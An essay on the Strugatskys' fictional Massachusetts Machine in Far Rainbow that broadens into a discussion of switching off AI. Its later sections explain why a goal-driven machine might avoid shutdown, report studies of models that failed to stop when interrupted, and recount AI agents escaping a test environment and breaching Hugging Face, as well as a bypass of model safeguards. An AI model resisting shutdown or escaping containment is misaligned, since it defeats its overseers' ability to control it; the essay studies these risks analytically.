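# The Strugatskys' Massachusetts Machine: A Story about AI Autonomy and Shutdown

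## What is the Massachusetts Machine, and which books mention it?

The Massachusetts Machine is a fictional computer in *Far Rainbow* (*Далёкая Радуга*), a short 1963 science fiction novel by the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky. A starship captain tells its story in about a page. Its builders ran it for four minutes, it began to do something that terrified at least one of them, and they switched it off only just in time. Nobody in the novel can explain what went wrong.

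Arkady (1925–1991) and Boris (1933–2012) Strugatsky were brothers who wrote most of their fiction together. Arkady trained as a translator from Japanese, served in the army until 1955, mostly in the Soviet Far East, and then worked for Moscow publishers, according to *СТРУГАЦКИЕ, БРАТЬЯ*, an entry in the Russian online encyclopaedia Krugosvet. Boris trained as an astronomer.

In the first half of the 1960s, the Strugatskys began to set their stories in one shared future, now known as the Noon Universe after their book *Noon: 22nd Century*. *Arkady and Boris Strugatsky*, an encyclopaedia article, counts nearly a dozen novellas set there. In this future, communism has won on Earth and abundance has done away with most manual labour. Arkady said that at first the brothers reused characters and settings when it suited them, and that they started to tie the books together only later. This matters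 when tracing a minor detail, such as a computer, from one book to the next.

A body called the Council governs this society. The characters of *Far Rainbow* never explain how it works, but one of their anecdotes gives an idea of its reach. The "project of the ten" was a proposal to the Council to give science part of the energy in the Fund of Abundance and to restrict humanity's basic needs for the sake of pure research. Its slogan was that scientists were ready to starve. Someone named Yamakawa answered that six billion children were not. The planet Rainbow has its own council, but the one in the anecdote is evidently responsible for all of humanity. It is presumably also the one that has forbidden anyone to restart the Massachusetts Machine.

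Rainbow is a planet that physicists have taken over as a laboratory. They are trying to transport objects instantaneously, and each attempt produces a Wave, a front that burns whatever it crosses. Eventually a Wave comes that they cannot stop. The conversation about the machine takes place earlier, in chapter 4, while the capital is still quiet.

The brothers wrote *Far Rainbow* in 1962. Znanie published it the next year in the anthology *Новая сигнальная*, and it was reprinted in 1964 in one volume with *Hard to Be a God*, as the science fiction scholar Darko Suvin (2022) records. Alan Myers made the first of two English translations for the Soviet publisher Mir in 1967. Macmillan published the second, by Antonina W. Bouis, in New York as Strugatskiĭ and Strugatskiĭ's *Far rainbow* (1979), together with *The Second Invasion from Mars* and an introduction by the American writer Theodore Sturgeon.

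The quotations that follow are English renderings of a Bulgarian translation, Стругацки and Стругацки's *Далечната планета* ("The Distant Planet"), and don't come from either of these or from the Russian. The order of events should still be reliable after two translations, but single words are less reliable, and much in this story depends on one verb.

### The story in chapter 4

Leonid Gorbovsky, the captain of the starship that has brought equipment to the planet Rainbow, is talking about shortages with three researchers, an elderly physicist named Alpa and two others named Banin and Hans. The researchers are queuing for ulmotrons, apparatus that every laboratory on the planet wants and few can get. Hans expects the most successful lines of research to take all the resources, until science consists of two or three fields that only the luminaries understand. Alpa gives the example of Lamondois,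 the leading physicist on Rainbow, who is pursuing one goal so hard that he has to ignore the striking things he discovers along the way.

Gorbovsky takes this up with a military metaphor. Science has a front, where it advances, and a rear, full of things it has passed and left unattended, and in his opinion all is not well in the rear. "For example, the Massachusetts Machine." So the machine first comes up as a piece of abandoned research. Few people think of it these days, he adds, because the craze for cybernetics has passed. (Cybernetics was the mid-20th-century science of control and communication in machines and living things, and in the Soviet Union of 1963 the craze was in full swing.)

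Banin has never heard of the Massachusetts Machine, or has forgotten it, so Gorbovsky explains. He begins with what he calls an ancient fear, that a machine might become cleverer than man and crush him. Half a century ago, he says, people in Massachusetts started up the most complex cybernetic device that had ever existed. It had "some sort of phenomenal speed, boundless memory and so on", and it worked for exactly four minutes.

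Then they switched it off, cemented all its inputs and outputs, diverted its power, planted mines and put barbed wire around it. "Real rusty barbed wire," he says, "believe it or not." He doesn't say who "they" were, though the builders are the obvious candidates.

Each measure has a different purpose. The cement stops signals from passing in or out. With the power supply gone, flipping the switch back is no longer enough to start the machine. The wire keeps people away. The mines could be meant to stop intruders or to blow up the machine itself, since the phrase fits both. Gorbovsky does not mention anyone taking the machine apart. As far as he knows, it is still standing behind its wire in Massachusetts, and his worry depends on its still being there.

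Banin asks what had actually happened.

"It began to behave," says Gorbovsky.

Banin does not understand. Gorbovsky replies that he doesn't either, "but they barely managed to switch it off". Gorbovsky once talked to one of the machine's creators, who took him by the shoulder, looked him in the eye and said only, "Leonid, it was terrifying."

There is no other testimony about the machine. Gorbovsky did not see it run, and the one witness he met told him only one sentence, which contained no facts.

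Gorbovsky ends by worrying that people could switch the machine on again. The Council has forbidden it, but he suggests that the Council could lift its own ban. He does not say when the Council imposed the ban, what reason it gave, or whether anyone has asked for it to be lifted.

Alpa mentions the machine twice more in the conversation. He retorts with its name when Banin daydreams about scientists who merge with their instruments, and later he compares the Wave to a second Massachusetts Machine, "only without an off switch".

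### What Gorbovsky leaves out

Nearly every part of the usual summary of the episode needs correcting. People tend to say, roughly, that a computer became autonomous after four minutes, so its makers shut it down.

Nobody in the conversation, including Gorbovsky, uses the word "autonomous". Gorbovsky says that the machine began to behave (*почнала да се държи* in the Bulgarian). He doesn't mean that it began to behave well, though "behave" on its own can mean that in English. The Bulgarian verb normally comes with a description of manner, such as "badly", "oddly" or "like a fool". Gorbovsky leaves the description out, so Banin's "I don't understand" is a natural reply.

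The bare verb "behave" can be read in at least two ways. Perhaps the machine behaved in a particular way that Gorbovsky can't describe because the creator didn't tell him how. Or perhaps the news was that it behaved at all, as a living creature does, when an ordinary device only functions or fails to function. On the second reading, the machine was acting on its own, which is close to what people mean by autonomy, and this is probably how that word entered the retellings. The odd phrasing makes this reading reasonable, but it is still an interpretation, and it depends on the exact wording of a translated phrase.

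The four minutes are also often misinterpreted. They are the total time the machine ran, and Gorbovsky does not say that it ran normally for four minutes and then changed. The trouble may have started in the first second or in the last minute, and how long the operators took to react is unknown.

Retellings also usually drop the word "barely", which makes the episode sound like an easy success in which people noticed a danger and pressed the button. In Gorbovsky's version they nearly failed, and he cannot say why. The machine may have obstructed them, though he doesn't describe it fighting back. It is equally possible that frightened people hesitated, argued, or could not reach the switch quickly.

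Gorbovsky also mentions no injuries or damage, attributes no aim to the machine, and reports no message from it. He does not claim that it was cleverer than its makers. He brings up superior intelligence as an old human fear, describes the hardware as very fast with a very large memory, and leaves his listeners to connect the two. The case that the machine was dangerous rests on its creator's fear, the narrow margin by which it was shut down, and the lengths to which people went afterwards to keep it off. These are decent evidence that people believed they had met something dreadful, but they reveal almost nothing about what it was.

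### The date of the experiment

Nobody in the conversation names a year, but the usual chronology of the Noon Universe dates the disaster on Rainbow to 2156. Half a century earlier is 2106, so the machine belongs to the early 22nd century, about 140 years after the book was published.

The exact year is uncertain because Gorbovsky is speaking in round numbers, and they may be very rough. As he leaves a few minutes later, he recites a line from *The Duel*, a novel by the Russian writer Alexander Kuprin, and says that the words are three centuries old. *The Duel* came out in 1905, so it would be about 250 years old in 2156, the usual date for the story. Either Gorbovsky or the usual date is off by about fifty years, which is as long as the whole interval between the machine and the conversation.

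The chronology of the series is loose. At the end of *Far Rainbow*, Gorbovsky stays behind on a planet that seems certain to perish, yet he turns up alive in later books. The brothers said they had forgotten what they had done with him. But Gorbovsky had met one of the machine's creators in person, which supports a date within living memory.

### Other books, and the "Massachusetts nightmare"

*Far Rainbow* is the only book that certainly mentions the Massachusetts Machine. All three mentions are in one conversation in chapter 4.

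Two late novels, *Beetle in the Anthill* (1979) and *The Time Wanderers* (1985), are natural places to look for further mentions of the machine. The first follows Maxim Kammerer, an investigator for COMCON-2, an agency that protects Earth from dangerous discoveries, and the second returns to both. A forbidden computer in Massachusetts would fall within the agency's remit. The machine isn't mentioned in the chapters of *Beetle in the Anthill* where Kammerer questions the museum worker Maya Glumova for a second time and then reports to his chief, but these are a small part of the novel. The rest of it, all of *The Time Wanderers* and the other Noon books are still unchecked, so the Strugatskys may have returned to the machine. Searching the Russian texts for "Массачусетс" would settle the question quickly.

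The first use of the episode's other name, "Massachusetts nightmare" (*Массачусетский кошмар*), remains untraced for the same reason. The phrase does not occur in the conversation on Rainbow, where Gorbovsky and Alpa speak only of the Massachusetts Machine, though the creator's one sentence could have prompted it. It may come from a fan encyclopaedia or a wiki. If it comes from one of the later novels instead, the phrase is the Strugatskys' own, and at least two books mention the machine.

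## What does the novel do with the story?

Gorbovsky tells the story of the machine while lying on some packing crates outside his own starship, with his gramophone playing. His listeners came for ulmotrons, didn't get any, and have nothing else to do. Several of them have pretended to be the ship's captain or navigator to get past the queue, and they take Gorbovsky for another impostor. Hans apparently never finds out that he was talking to the real captain. The listeners therefore have reason to doubt Gorbovsky when he says "believe it or not" about the barbed wire. He didn't invent the machine, though, since Alpa nods several times at its name before the story begins.

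### Why Gorbovsky brings it up

Up to this point, the characters have been discussing how research outgrows its supplies, which Alpa explains with arithmetic. Suppose a fruitful problem needs one unit of equipment. It gives rise to ten new problems, each of which goes a level deeper into matter and needs ten units, so the next round needs a hundred. He guesses that the average researcher now uses about twenty times as much energy and equipment as in his youth, while the ratio of people who make equipment to people who use it has hardly changed. Whoever has the most promising problem gets the most equipment, and has to keep racing ahead to go on getting it.

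Gorbovsky is interested in what such a race leaves behind. He calls these things the "white spots" of science, like the blank areas on an old map, and the machine is his first example. It is an odd example because a blank area is normally a place nobody has visited. People did visit this one, but they took fright and left, and nobody went on to find out what had happened there.

A few minutes earlier, Gorbovsky has argued against thinking like a machine. Alpa has been complaining that billions of people paint pictures and write verse when they could be doing science. Gorbovsky spells out the thought Alpa can't bring himself to finish, which is to take away the artists' brushes and pens, put them through short courses in training camps, and make them build equipment for the physicists. Alpa admits that the idea disgusts and frightens him, and that it keeps occurring to people anyway. Gorbovsky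 calls it sterile and says it sets "machine logic" against morality and upbringing, a conflict that machine logic always loses.

In this exchange, machine logic is the human habit of treating people as spare capacity. Gorbovsky is quite sure that this logic will lose. Because he doesn't expect machines to win, it is more interesting that the Massachusetts machine bothers him.

### Four reactions

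Banin calls the story nonsense and says it doesn't interest him. He gives no reason, and he says much the same about nearly everything. In one conversation he also dismisses the idea of conscripting the artists, Hans's prediction that science will shrink to two or three fields, and a theory that humanity is about to split in two. His verdict on the machine is a weak argument, but it shows how a busy, competent researcher in this society reacts to an old warning irrelevant to his own work.

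Hans simply enjoys it. "That's quite something," he says, as one might after a good ghost story.

Alpa offers the only real counter-argument when he mutters that every age has its own evil sorcerers and ghosts. On his view, people who were mad about cybernetics frightened themselves with a computer as their ancestors had with witches, so the fear is evidence about the period and not about the machine. That could well explain why the story spread. It explains less well why the creator, who was presumably present and needed no legend, was afraid, or why people laid mines. Alpa doesn't stick to this view, since he later uses the machine twice as a serious comparison.

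Gorbovsky's own attitude is ambiguous. He says the machine interests him because the Council could still allow a restart: "why shouldn't they lift the ban?" Most readers will take this as a worry that the Council could reverse its decision, but he could also be suggesting that it should. He has just complained that science leaves strange things unexplored, so he might well want the Council to let researchers study the machine again.

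The worried reading is the better one. Gorbovsky introduces the machine with the old fear of being crushed by something cleverer, and says that all is not well in the rear of science. A moment later he discusses another failed experiment in the same way. When Alpa objects that the people involved are dead, he answers that this isn't the point, because they set a precedent. In both cases he is thinking about somebody trying it again. Still, he never says that the ban should stay, or what he would do with the machine.

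### "It began to behave"

The Bulgarian phrase in Стругацки and Стругацки probably translates the Russian *начала вести себя* or *начала себя вести*, which differ only in word order, but the original wording still needs checking. If either is right, the Russian and Bulgarian verbs work the same way here. Both are reflexive (the Russian literally means "to lead oneself" and the Bulgarian "to hold oneself"), and both normally need a word to describe the behaviour.

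The reflexive form is weak grammatical evidence that the machine began to conduct *itself* and so had revealed a self, though this boldest interpretation tempts some readers. Speakers don't hear a self in such verbs any more than English speakers hear one in "the problem resolved itself." In the next chapter Matvei, the director of Rainbow, complains that the physicists never know how the Wave will behave. The Bulgarian translators use the same verb there, and Matvei doesn't think the Wave has a self. Gorbovsky's sentence is so strange because it lacks the "how" that Matvei includes.

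A more modest possibility is that the machine misbehaved, as in the English "it started acting up," which would fit the trouble people had switching it off. But engineers can usually say something about a fault, and they respond to an ordinary one by repairing the equipment and trying again, not by surrounding it with a minefield.

The word "autonomous" implies that the machine acted on its own account. This reading explains the precautions better than a fault does, and it doesn't require the machine to have had a self or any inner life. It is the best of the three readings if one has to choose, but the novel leaves the question open. Gorbovsky is as baffled as Banin, so he isn't hiding a clearer version. The Strugatskys could have added "strangely" or "like a living thing", but they left the sentence unfinished where the explanation should come, probably on purpose.

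### The Thirteen and Camill

Alpa's remark about sorcerers reminds Gorbovsky of the Thirteen, a group of scientists who merged themselves with machines. Banin, who dismissed the Massachusetts Machine, finds this story attractive. He imagines a researcher of pure reason, without weaknesses, passions or emotional outbursts, who could improve his body without limit. Such a person would be his own instrument and would never have to queue for an ulmotron. He would also be invulnerable and immortal.

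"Excuse me, but that's not a human being," Alpa mutters. "That's the Massachusetts Machine."

Alpa goes beyond what Gorbovsky said, which covered the machine's speed and memory but not bare reason or a lack of feeling. A minute or two after grouping the machine with ghosts, Alpa makes it a type, the pure intellect with nothing human left in it. Later readers who picture a cold superior mind in Massachusetts are following Alpa more than Gorbovsky.

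Hans then asks how the Thirteen could have died if they were immortal. Gorbovsky says they destroyed themselves, evidently because it isn't pleasant to be a human laboratory.

One of them is in fact alive and on the planet. Camill is a scientist who always wears a white plastic helmet over his forehead and ears, has round unblinking eyes, and turns up without warning. People find him tiresome. In the first chapter Tanya, a teacher, asks him to multiply 685 by 3,800,053, evidently to find out whether he is a machine. "A lot," says Camill. "Something like three billion." (The answer is about 2.6 billion.) She is disappointed that he is so imprecise. Two chapters later a young physicist, Robert Sklyarov, finds him dead under a wrecked aircraft. Soon afterwards Camill appears alive on a screen at another station and warns everyone that a new type of Wave is coming.

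Camill admits what he is only in the last chapter, on a beach, when Gorbovsky has no one left to tell. When Gorbovsky asks whether he is human, Camill says, "I don't know. I am the last of the Thirteen." He has died and revived three times that day, and each time it hurt. He explains that the experiment failed. Ordinary people want things they can't have, while he can do things but doesn't want to, and he finds this unbearably sad.

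Gorbovsky says that being able to do things and not wanting to comes from the machine, and the sadness comes from the man. Camill tells him that he understands nothing. Camill says people who dream of a bodiless reason begin by rationing love, music and green hills because science demands total concentration. They notice how much happiness they are losing, and this torments them, so they cut out the half of themselves that minds the loss. They are left with doubt, and then loneliness. Camill expects to revive a fourth time that night, alone on a dead planet covered in ash and snow.

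This answers Banin's daydream point by point, including the immortality, which has become the worst part. It also complicates Alpa's retort. If Camill is the nearest thing in the book to a Massachusetts Machine, he is nothing like the one people used to fear. He crushes nobody and has no ambition to. Although he says he wants nothing, he spends much of the day trying to save people. He had predicted that the latest experiment would end badly, but Matvei admits that he ignored Camill because the physicists did. During the emergency Camill gives Robert kind advice, to leave the equipment and go to Tanya, whom Robert loves, but Robert doesn't take it.

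The story of Camill and the Thirteen doesn't explain what happened in Massachusetts. The novel connects them with the machine only through one remark by Alpa, and a man who cut away his emotions is a poor guide to a device that may never have had any. Banin finds the idea of pure reason alluring and Alpa finds it monstrous, but the Strugatskys use Camill to make it pitiable.

### The Wave

Alpa wants to return the conversation to practical matters. He says that if Gorbovsky is so concerned about the neglected rear of science, he should look at the Wave. There is an eruption every week, Alpa says, and the people studying it work like amateurs. He hopes the Wave won't turn into a second Massachusetts Machine without a switch.

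When he argued against Banin, the machine stood for a mind that was no longer human. Here he compares the Wave to the machine, and since the Wave has no mind, the machine stands only for something that people started and may be unable to stop. This second comparison is closer to what Gorbovsky said, because his evidence was almost all about how hard the machine was to switch off rather than what sort of mind it had.

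Alpa's warning also comes too late. Shortly afterwards, Gorbovsky reaches Matvei's office and finds Étienne Lamondois, the leading physicist, talking with delight about everything his colleagues have learned from the Wave in the past three hours. Lamondois admits that he should have paid attention to this magnificent phenomenon years ago, and that he owes an apology to Aristotle, a colleague he quarrelled with, who took it seriously. He requests new recording equipment. Matvei tells him that there is something childish about him, because he plays and breaks whatever the grown-ups hold dear.

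As a defence, the physicists send out "charybdes", huge remote-controlled tanks that absorb energy, spaced half a kilometre apart in a line from horizon to horizon. The tanks help to break up the first Wave, which is of a familiar kind. The second is of a new kind, and it pushes the tanks back and then breaks through in both the north and the south. The only starship on the planet is too small to carry everyone. Gorbovsky fills it with children, puts someone else in command and stays behind.

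Nobody stops the Wave. In the final scene two black walls stand almost to the top of the sky, with a strip of blue and a setting sun between them. A group of test pilots swim out towards the sun, singing and carrying a blinded friend. The book ends before the walls meet. Some physicists are still burying their archives, and Gorbovsky is amused that the most sceptical people on Rainbow now hope for a miracle, but none happens in the book.

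So Alpa was right about which danger to fear, and the machine stays behind its wire and plays no part in the disaster. Its main purpose in the plot seems to be to show the reader research that nearly escaped its makers' control, an hour or so before the research on Rainbow does escape. It escapes as the Wave, which nobody on the crates would have called a machine. The comparison is unflattering to Rainbow, because the people in Massachusetts stopped after four minutes and didn't try again, while the physicists watched their experiments scorch the ground for years and carried on because they saw the Wave as a distraction from the problem that brought in the equipment.

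The novel's disaster may have come from the 1959 film of *On the Beach* rather than from cybernetics. According to TV Tropes, a wiki written by fans, the brothers saw the film in 1962, found it devastating, and took their inspiration directly from it. In the film, the survivors of a nuclear war wait in Australia for the fallout to reach them. A fan wiki is weak evidence of what the brothers had in mind, but both stories clearly show people with nothing left to try saying goodbye to each other as a deadly by-product of physics drifts towards them. If the wiki is right, the catastrophe was modelled on the bomb, and the computer was a side story.

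Husmann's thesis at Durham University pairs *Far Rainbow* with *Escape Attempt*, another of the Strugatskys' books from the early 1960s, and Andrey Kozlov's dissertation at Fribourg is about the changing ideology of their work. It is still unclear whether either of them, or any other critic, discusses the Massachusetts Machine. Until someone finds such a discussion, any reading of the machine has to be supported from the novel itself.

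## Does the story hold up as an argument about switching off a machine?

People were already discussing how to switch off a clever machine when the Strugatskys wrote *Far Rainbow* in 1962. In a BBC talk in May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing supposed that a machine might one day think better than people. Even if people could control it by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote this remark in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), then ask whether the switch would work, which Turing did not address.

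The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* launched the subject, did worry about the switch. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that when a machine handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because they can't sense where their limbs are. Similarly, a working switch is little use to someone who can't tell what the machine is doing. Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only after it has finished its task.

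Wiener feared that people would understand their machines too late. By this standard the builders in Massachusetts did oddly well, because they acted in time even though, as far as Gorbovsky knows, they never understood the machine.

Wiener may also be the reason the machine is in Massachusetts. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a Georgian edition of his *Cybernetics and Society*, published by a state press in Tbilisi in 1961, lists that post under his name on the title page. The brothers are unlikely to have read him in Georgian, but the edition shows that Soviet publishers were identifying Wiener to ordinary readers by his post in Massachusetts. The link is still an inference, since the brothers don't explain the name in any known commentary or draft, and they could have picked Massachusetts simply because it was known for American computing.

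The Strugatskys' story also faintly echoes one of Wiener's examples, "The Monkey's Paw" by W. W. Jacobs, in which a sergeant major has had three wishes granted and finds the experience too terrible to relate. The creator who spoke to Gorbovsky would likewise say only that it was terrifying. But many ghost stories have witnesses who won't describe what they saw, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing.

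### What the shutdown depended on

The shutdown worked because someone was watching, the danger showed within minutes, and the people in charge acted without waiting for an explanation. The machine also had not spread or learned to resist enough to matter, and the ban on restarting it has held. In real cases, each of these conditions can easily fail.

Watching a machine is not enough if nobody feels responsible for stopping it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally pressed it, but the man died ten days later. Stopping an escalator takes no expertise or permission. The builders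 in Gorbovsky's story had a harder decision to make, but the machine was theirs, and they presumably had no doubt that stopping it was their job.

Perez also had two language models classify recorded incidents of harm from AI, and found no sign that the system was stopped in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. That figure probably understates people's ability to stop machines, because a system stopped before it does harm is less likely to enter such a database.

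The Massachusetts Machine alarmed its makers almost at once, but according to Perez, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) more often fail by drifting, taking one sensible-looking step after another until they cross a line. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps ahead, so drift can be detected if someone has built a monitor. Perez adds that more capable systems may give fewer early warnings, and then a clean record would no longer be reassuring. If the machine had not begun to "behave" until its fifth year, there might have been nobody in the room to switch it off.

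The idea that people would stop something they don't understand is more realistic than it sounds. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of their test environment, and some 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The defenders needed a good idea of what their own systems normally looked like, but they didn't need to understand the intruder.

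The same incident shows the weakness of the story's picture of a single machine in a single place. Hugging Face could protect its own computers, but it could not switch off OpenAI's. Perez makes this point about AI agents in general, writing that a stop at one site may leave the activity running at another. Barbed wire can only enclose a machine that is in one place. Even in the novel, the machine had inputs and outputs, and people cemented them after the four minutes were up. The cement could not have stopped anything harmful that had already gone out, and Gorbovsky doesn't say what the outputs were connected to.

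Perez concludes that stopping a system that resists must rely on controls the system cannot alter, such as its access to accounts, networks or power. The people in Massachusetts used such a control when they diverted the power supply, though only after the crisis.

The last condition is that the ban holds. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, because someone had found a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It then trained a filter against the bypass, and the models were back by 1 July, less than three weeks after the order. The Council's ban has apparently lasted for decades. But many users wanted Anthropic's models back, and the company had a known fault to fix. Nobody needs the Massachusetts Machine for anything, and that has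 probably done more than the mines to keep the ban in place.

### How much can happen in four minutes?

Suppose one of the builders needs a minute to decide. A fast computer of the early 1960s performed perhaps 100,000 operations a second, or six million in that minute. A single modern processor ordinarily performs a billion a second, or 60 billion in that minute, which would take a person doing one step a second about 1,900 years. Over the full four minutes, the processor would perform 240 billion operations. Gorbovsky's machine, with its "phenomenal speed", was presumably faster still.

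A step in a calculation isn't an action in the world, so the builder's minute may not be as hopeless as these numbers make it look. A machine that spends all 60 billion steps on the digits of pi changes nothing around it. If it can affect its surroundings only through a valve that takes ten seconds to move, it can move the valve only six times in that minute, even with a processor a thousand times faster.

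Slow machines can be ruinous too. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The production line was slow enough for anyone to follow, but the owner didn't know that nobody was buying the bottles. Wiener says such trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

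To prevent irreversible harm, people must notice the problem, decide to act, and cut the power in time. Suppose these steps take 30, 60 and 20 seconds, or 110 in total. If the harm takes four minutes to become irreversible, people have more than two minutes to spare. If it takes 90 seconds, they are 20 seconds late, even though the machine's processor is no faster than in the first case. Gorbovsky's listeners can't make this calculation because he doesn't say when the trouble started.

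A crew can decide faster if it agrees, before turning the machine on, to cut the power at the first thing it can't explain, because most of the decision is then already made.

### Stop first, ask later?

Wiener's argument about time is the best reason for such a rule. If understanding a machine takes longer than the machine takes to act, then waiting to understand it before stopping it means, in practice, not stopping it. Comparing the possible losses also favors stopping first. Suppose the builders thought there was only one chance in a hundred that the machine was dangerous, but that a disaster would be a thousand times as bad as a ruined experiment. The expected loss from carrying on would then equal ten ruined experiments (a thousand divided by a hundred), compared with one from stopping.

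This calculation works because little is lost by abandoning a four-minute-old experiment. Other shutdowns can cause large losses or danger. Perez points out that an abrupt halt in a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Even stopping an escalator needlessly can injure riders. When Anthropic withdrew its models, it argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The more people depend on a machine, the better the reason for stopping it has to be. The rule also justifies a pause, but extending that pause into a fifty-year ban requires a further argument.

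The main objection to how the builders handled the machine is that nobody can learn from a shutdown that was never explained. Anyone designing the next great computer would want to know what to avoid, and Gorbovsky can't say whether the trouble came from the speed, the memory, the program or a loose wire. Fifty years on, Banin doesn't know the story and Alpa can put it down to superstition. As far as Gorbovsky tells us, the Council has no test for when a restart would be safe, so its ban rests on the fear felt by witnesses, who are dying out. If someone proposed lifting the ban, its defenders couldn't say what danger it prevents.

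This is a fair criticism of what people did afterwards, but not of what they did during the four minutes. Hugging Face also stopped first, and investigations followed. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published an independent one. They replaced the first account, which had blamed a single system. In Massachusetts people cemented the inputs and outputs, which must have made the machine harder to examine, and Gorbovsky mentions no logs or report. They may have feared that studying the machine would mean running it again. Reading its memory with the power off would have been a compromise, but we don't learn from the novel whether anyone tried.

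Real institutions have hardly done better on this point. Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None of them fully settles what people must preserve after a stop, or when the system may run again.

### Why a machine might avoid being stopped

Gorbovsky's "barely" may mean only that frightened people were slow. Researchers have since described another reason a machine might be hard to switch off. A machine that pursues a goal usually can't achieve it while switched off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, has said that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine could therefore avoid being switched off without any fear of death or instinct for survival.

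Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are the usual source for the idea that uncertainty can weaken this incentive. In their game, a robot is supposed to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can allow the action or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of gaining the human 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a sensible human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 6. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because it learns from a press of the switch that the action was bad.

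A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 points has nothing to learn from the human. If the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 points and acting at once is worth 10, so this robot has a reason to get around the switch. The uncertain robot would still wait for the same human, since waiting is worth 5 points to it and acting only 2. It would stop waiting if the human erred more than 40% of the time.

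Alpa's remark about ghosts matters more here than in the novel. If the builders switched the machine off because they had noticed something bad, even something they couldn't put into words, an uncertain machine would have had reason to let them. The human in the game never gives an explanation either. But if the builders were only frightening themselves, their decision carried no information, and the machine had no incentive to defer to them.

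The result has other limits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human is fully informed. When human and machine each see only part of the situation, the machine can have a reason to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that with a human of limited rationality, uncertainty is necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, for the machine to leave its switch alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights a trade-off from earlier work. When people make mistakes, a machine that always obeys can serve them less well than one that acts on what they really want.

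A designer might instead deduct points when the machine disobeys, but a machine that loses 1,000 points for ignoring the switch still gains by ignoring it to finish a task worth 1,001. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) therefore argues that no ordinary scale of points is enough, and that the command to stop has to outrank every other goal.

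In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as all this suggests. Thorstad argues that a machine may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of them. An urgent request to stop would also be evidence that something is wrong. Thorstad compares the machine to a pet dog that drops food it has found in the street when told to, even though it would rather eat it. The comparison holds only if the machine cares at least a little about its owner, and the main dispute is whether builders can count on that.

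Current models usually stop when told to, but not always. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted seven models during software tasks. None stopped every time, and the worst failed to stop 11.7% of the time in one setting. Most did worse when they could not check who was asking. Some models resisted far more often in an experiment first published in 2025, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. Both studies test how models respond to a message telling them to stop, but in Gorbovsky's story nobody asks the machine to stop.

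## How do Russian-language writers on AI risk use the episode?

Russian-language writers on AI risk do not appear to use the episode, though the search was brief. Three web searches in Russian, for the machine's two names and for the phrase "начала себя вести" ("began to behave"), and a news search turned up no article, essay or interview that uses the story in an argument about AI. The results showed only the opening lines of each page, so the searches could easily have missed a passing mention further down.

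The search also missed the most likely sources. It did not cover Alexey Turchin, who writes in Russian about threats to human survival; Sergey Pereslegin, a critic who has written commentaries on the Strugatskys; Habr, a website popular with Russian-speaking programmers; or the Russian rationalist sites that discuss AI risk. It also left out the online interviews in which Boris Strugatsky answered readers' questions. If he ever explained the machine or gave his opinion of AI, he may well have done it there. So citations may exist, and the mistakes in the common summary, in which the computer becomes "autonomous", cannot yet be traced to a particular author.

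None of five Russian-language articles on AI or dangerous technology from 2020 to 2025 mentions Gorbovsky's story of the Massachusetts machine, though one might expect to find it there. The sample is small and haphazard, but it does show what such writers cite where the story would fit.

### The machines they cite instead

Sergeev and Sergeeva (2023), in *Искусственный интеллект и человек* ("Artificial Intelligence and Humans"), sort the AIs of science fiction into five types by their attitude to people. Mike, the computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, is simply a friend, and helps lunar revolutionaries by bombarding Earth with rocks. Isaac Asimov's robots are friendly within built-in ethical limits. Stanisław Lem's supercomputer GOLEM XIV is neutral and barely interested in human affairs. The computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001* has goals that diverge from its crew's,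 and the Terminator is an open enemy.

The Massachusetts Machine would be hard to add to this list, because using the list requires knowing a machine's aim, and Gorbovsky doesn't mention one. The machine could have been hostile or indifferent, or even friendly, since a friendly machine can also frighten people.

Sergeev and Sergeeva end by suggesting that science fiction can offer ways to prevent the risks of AI as well as predict them. The Strugatskys' story seems to fit this suggestion, since people switch the machine off in time. Sergeev and Sergeeva also doubt that an AI could be kept in a closed environment without network access, because a mind superior to ours would sooner or later find a way out. The cement and barbed wire around the Massachusetts machine don't refute this, because the machine was already off.

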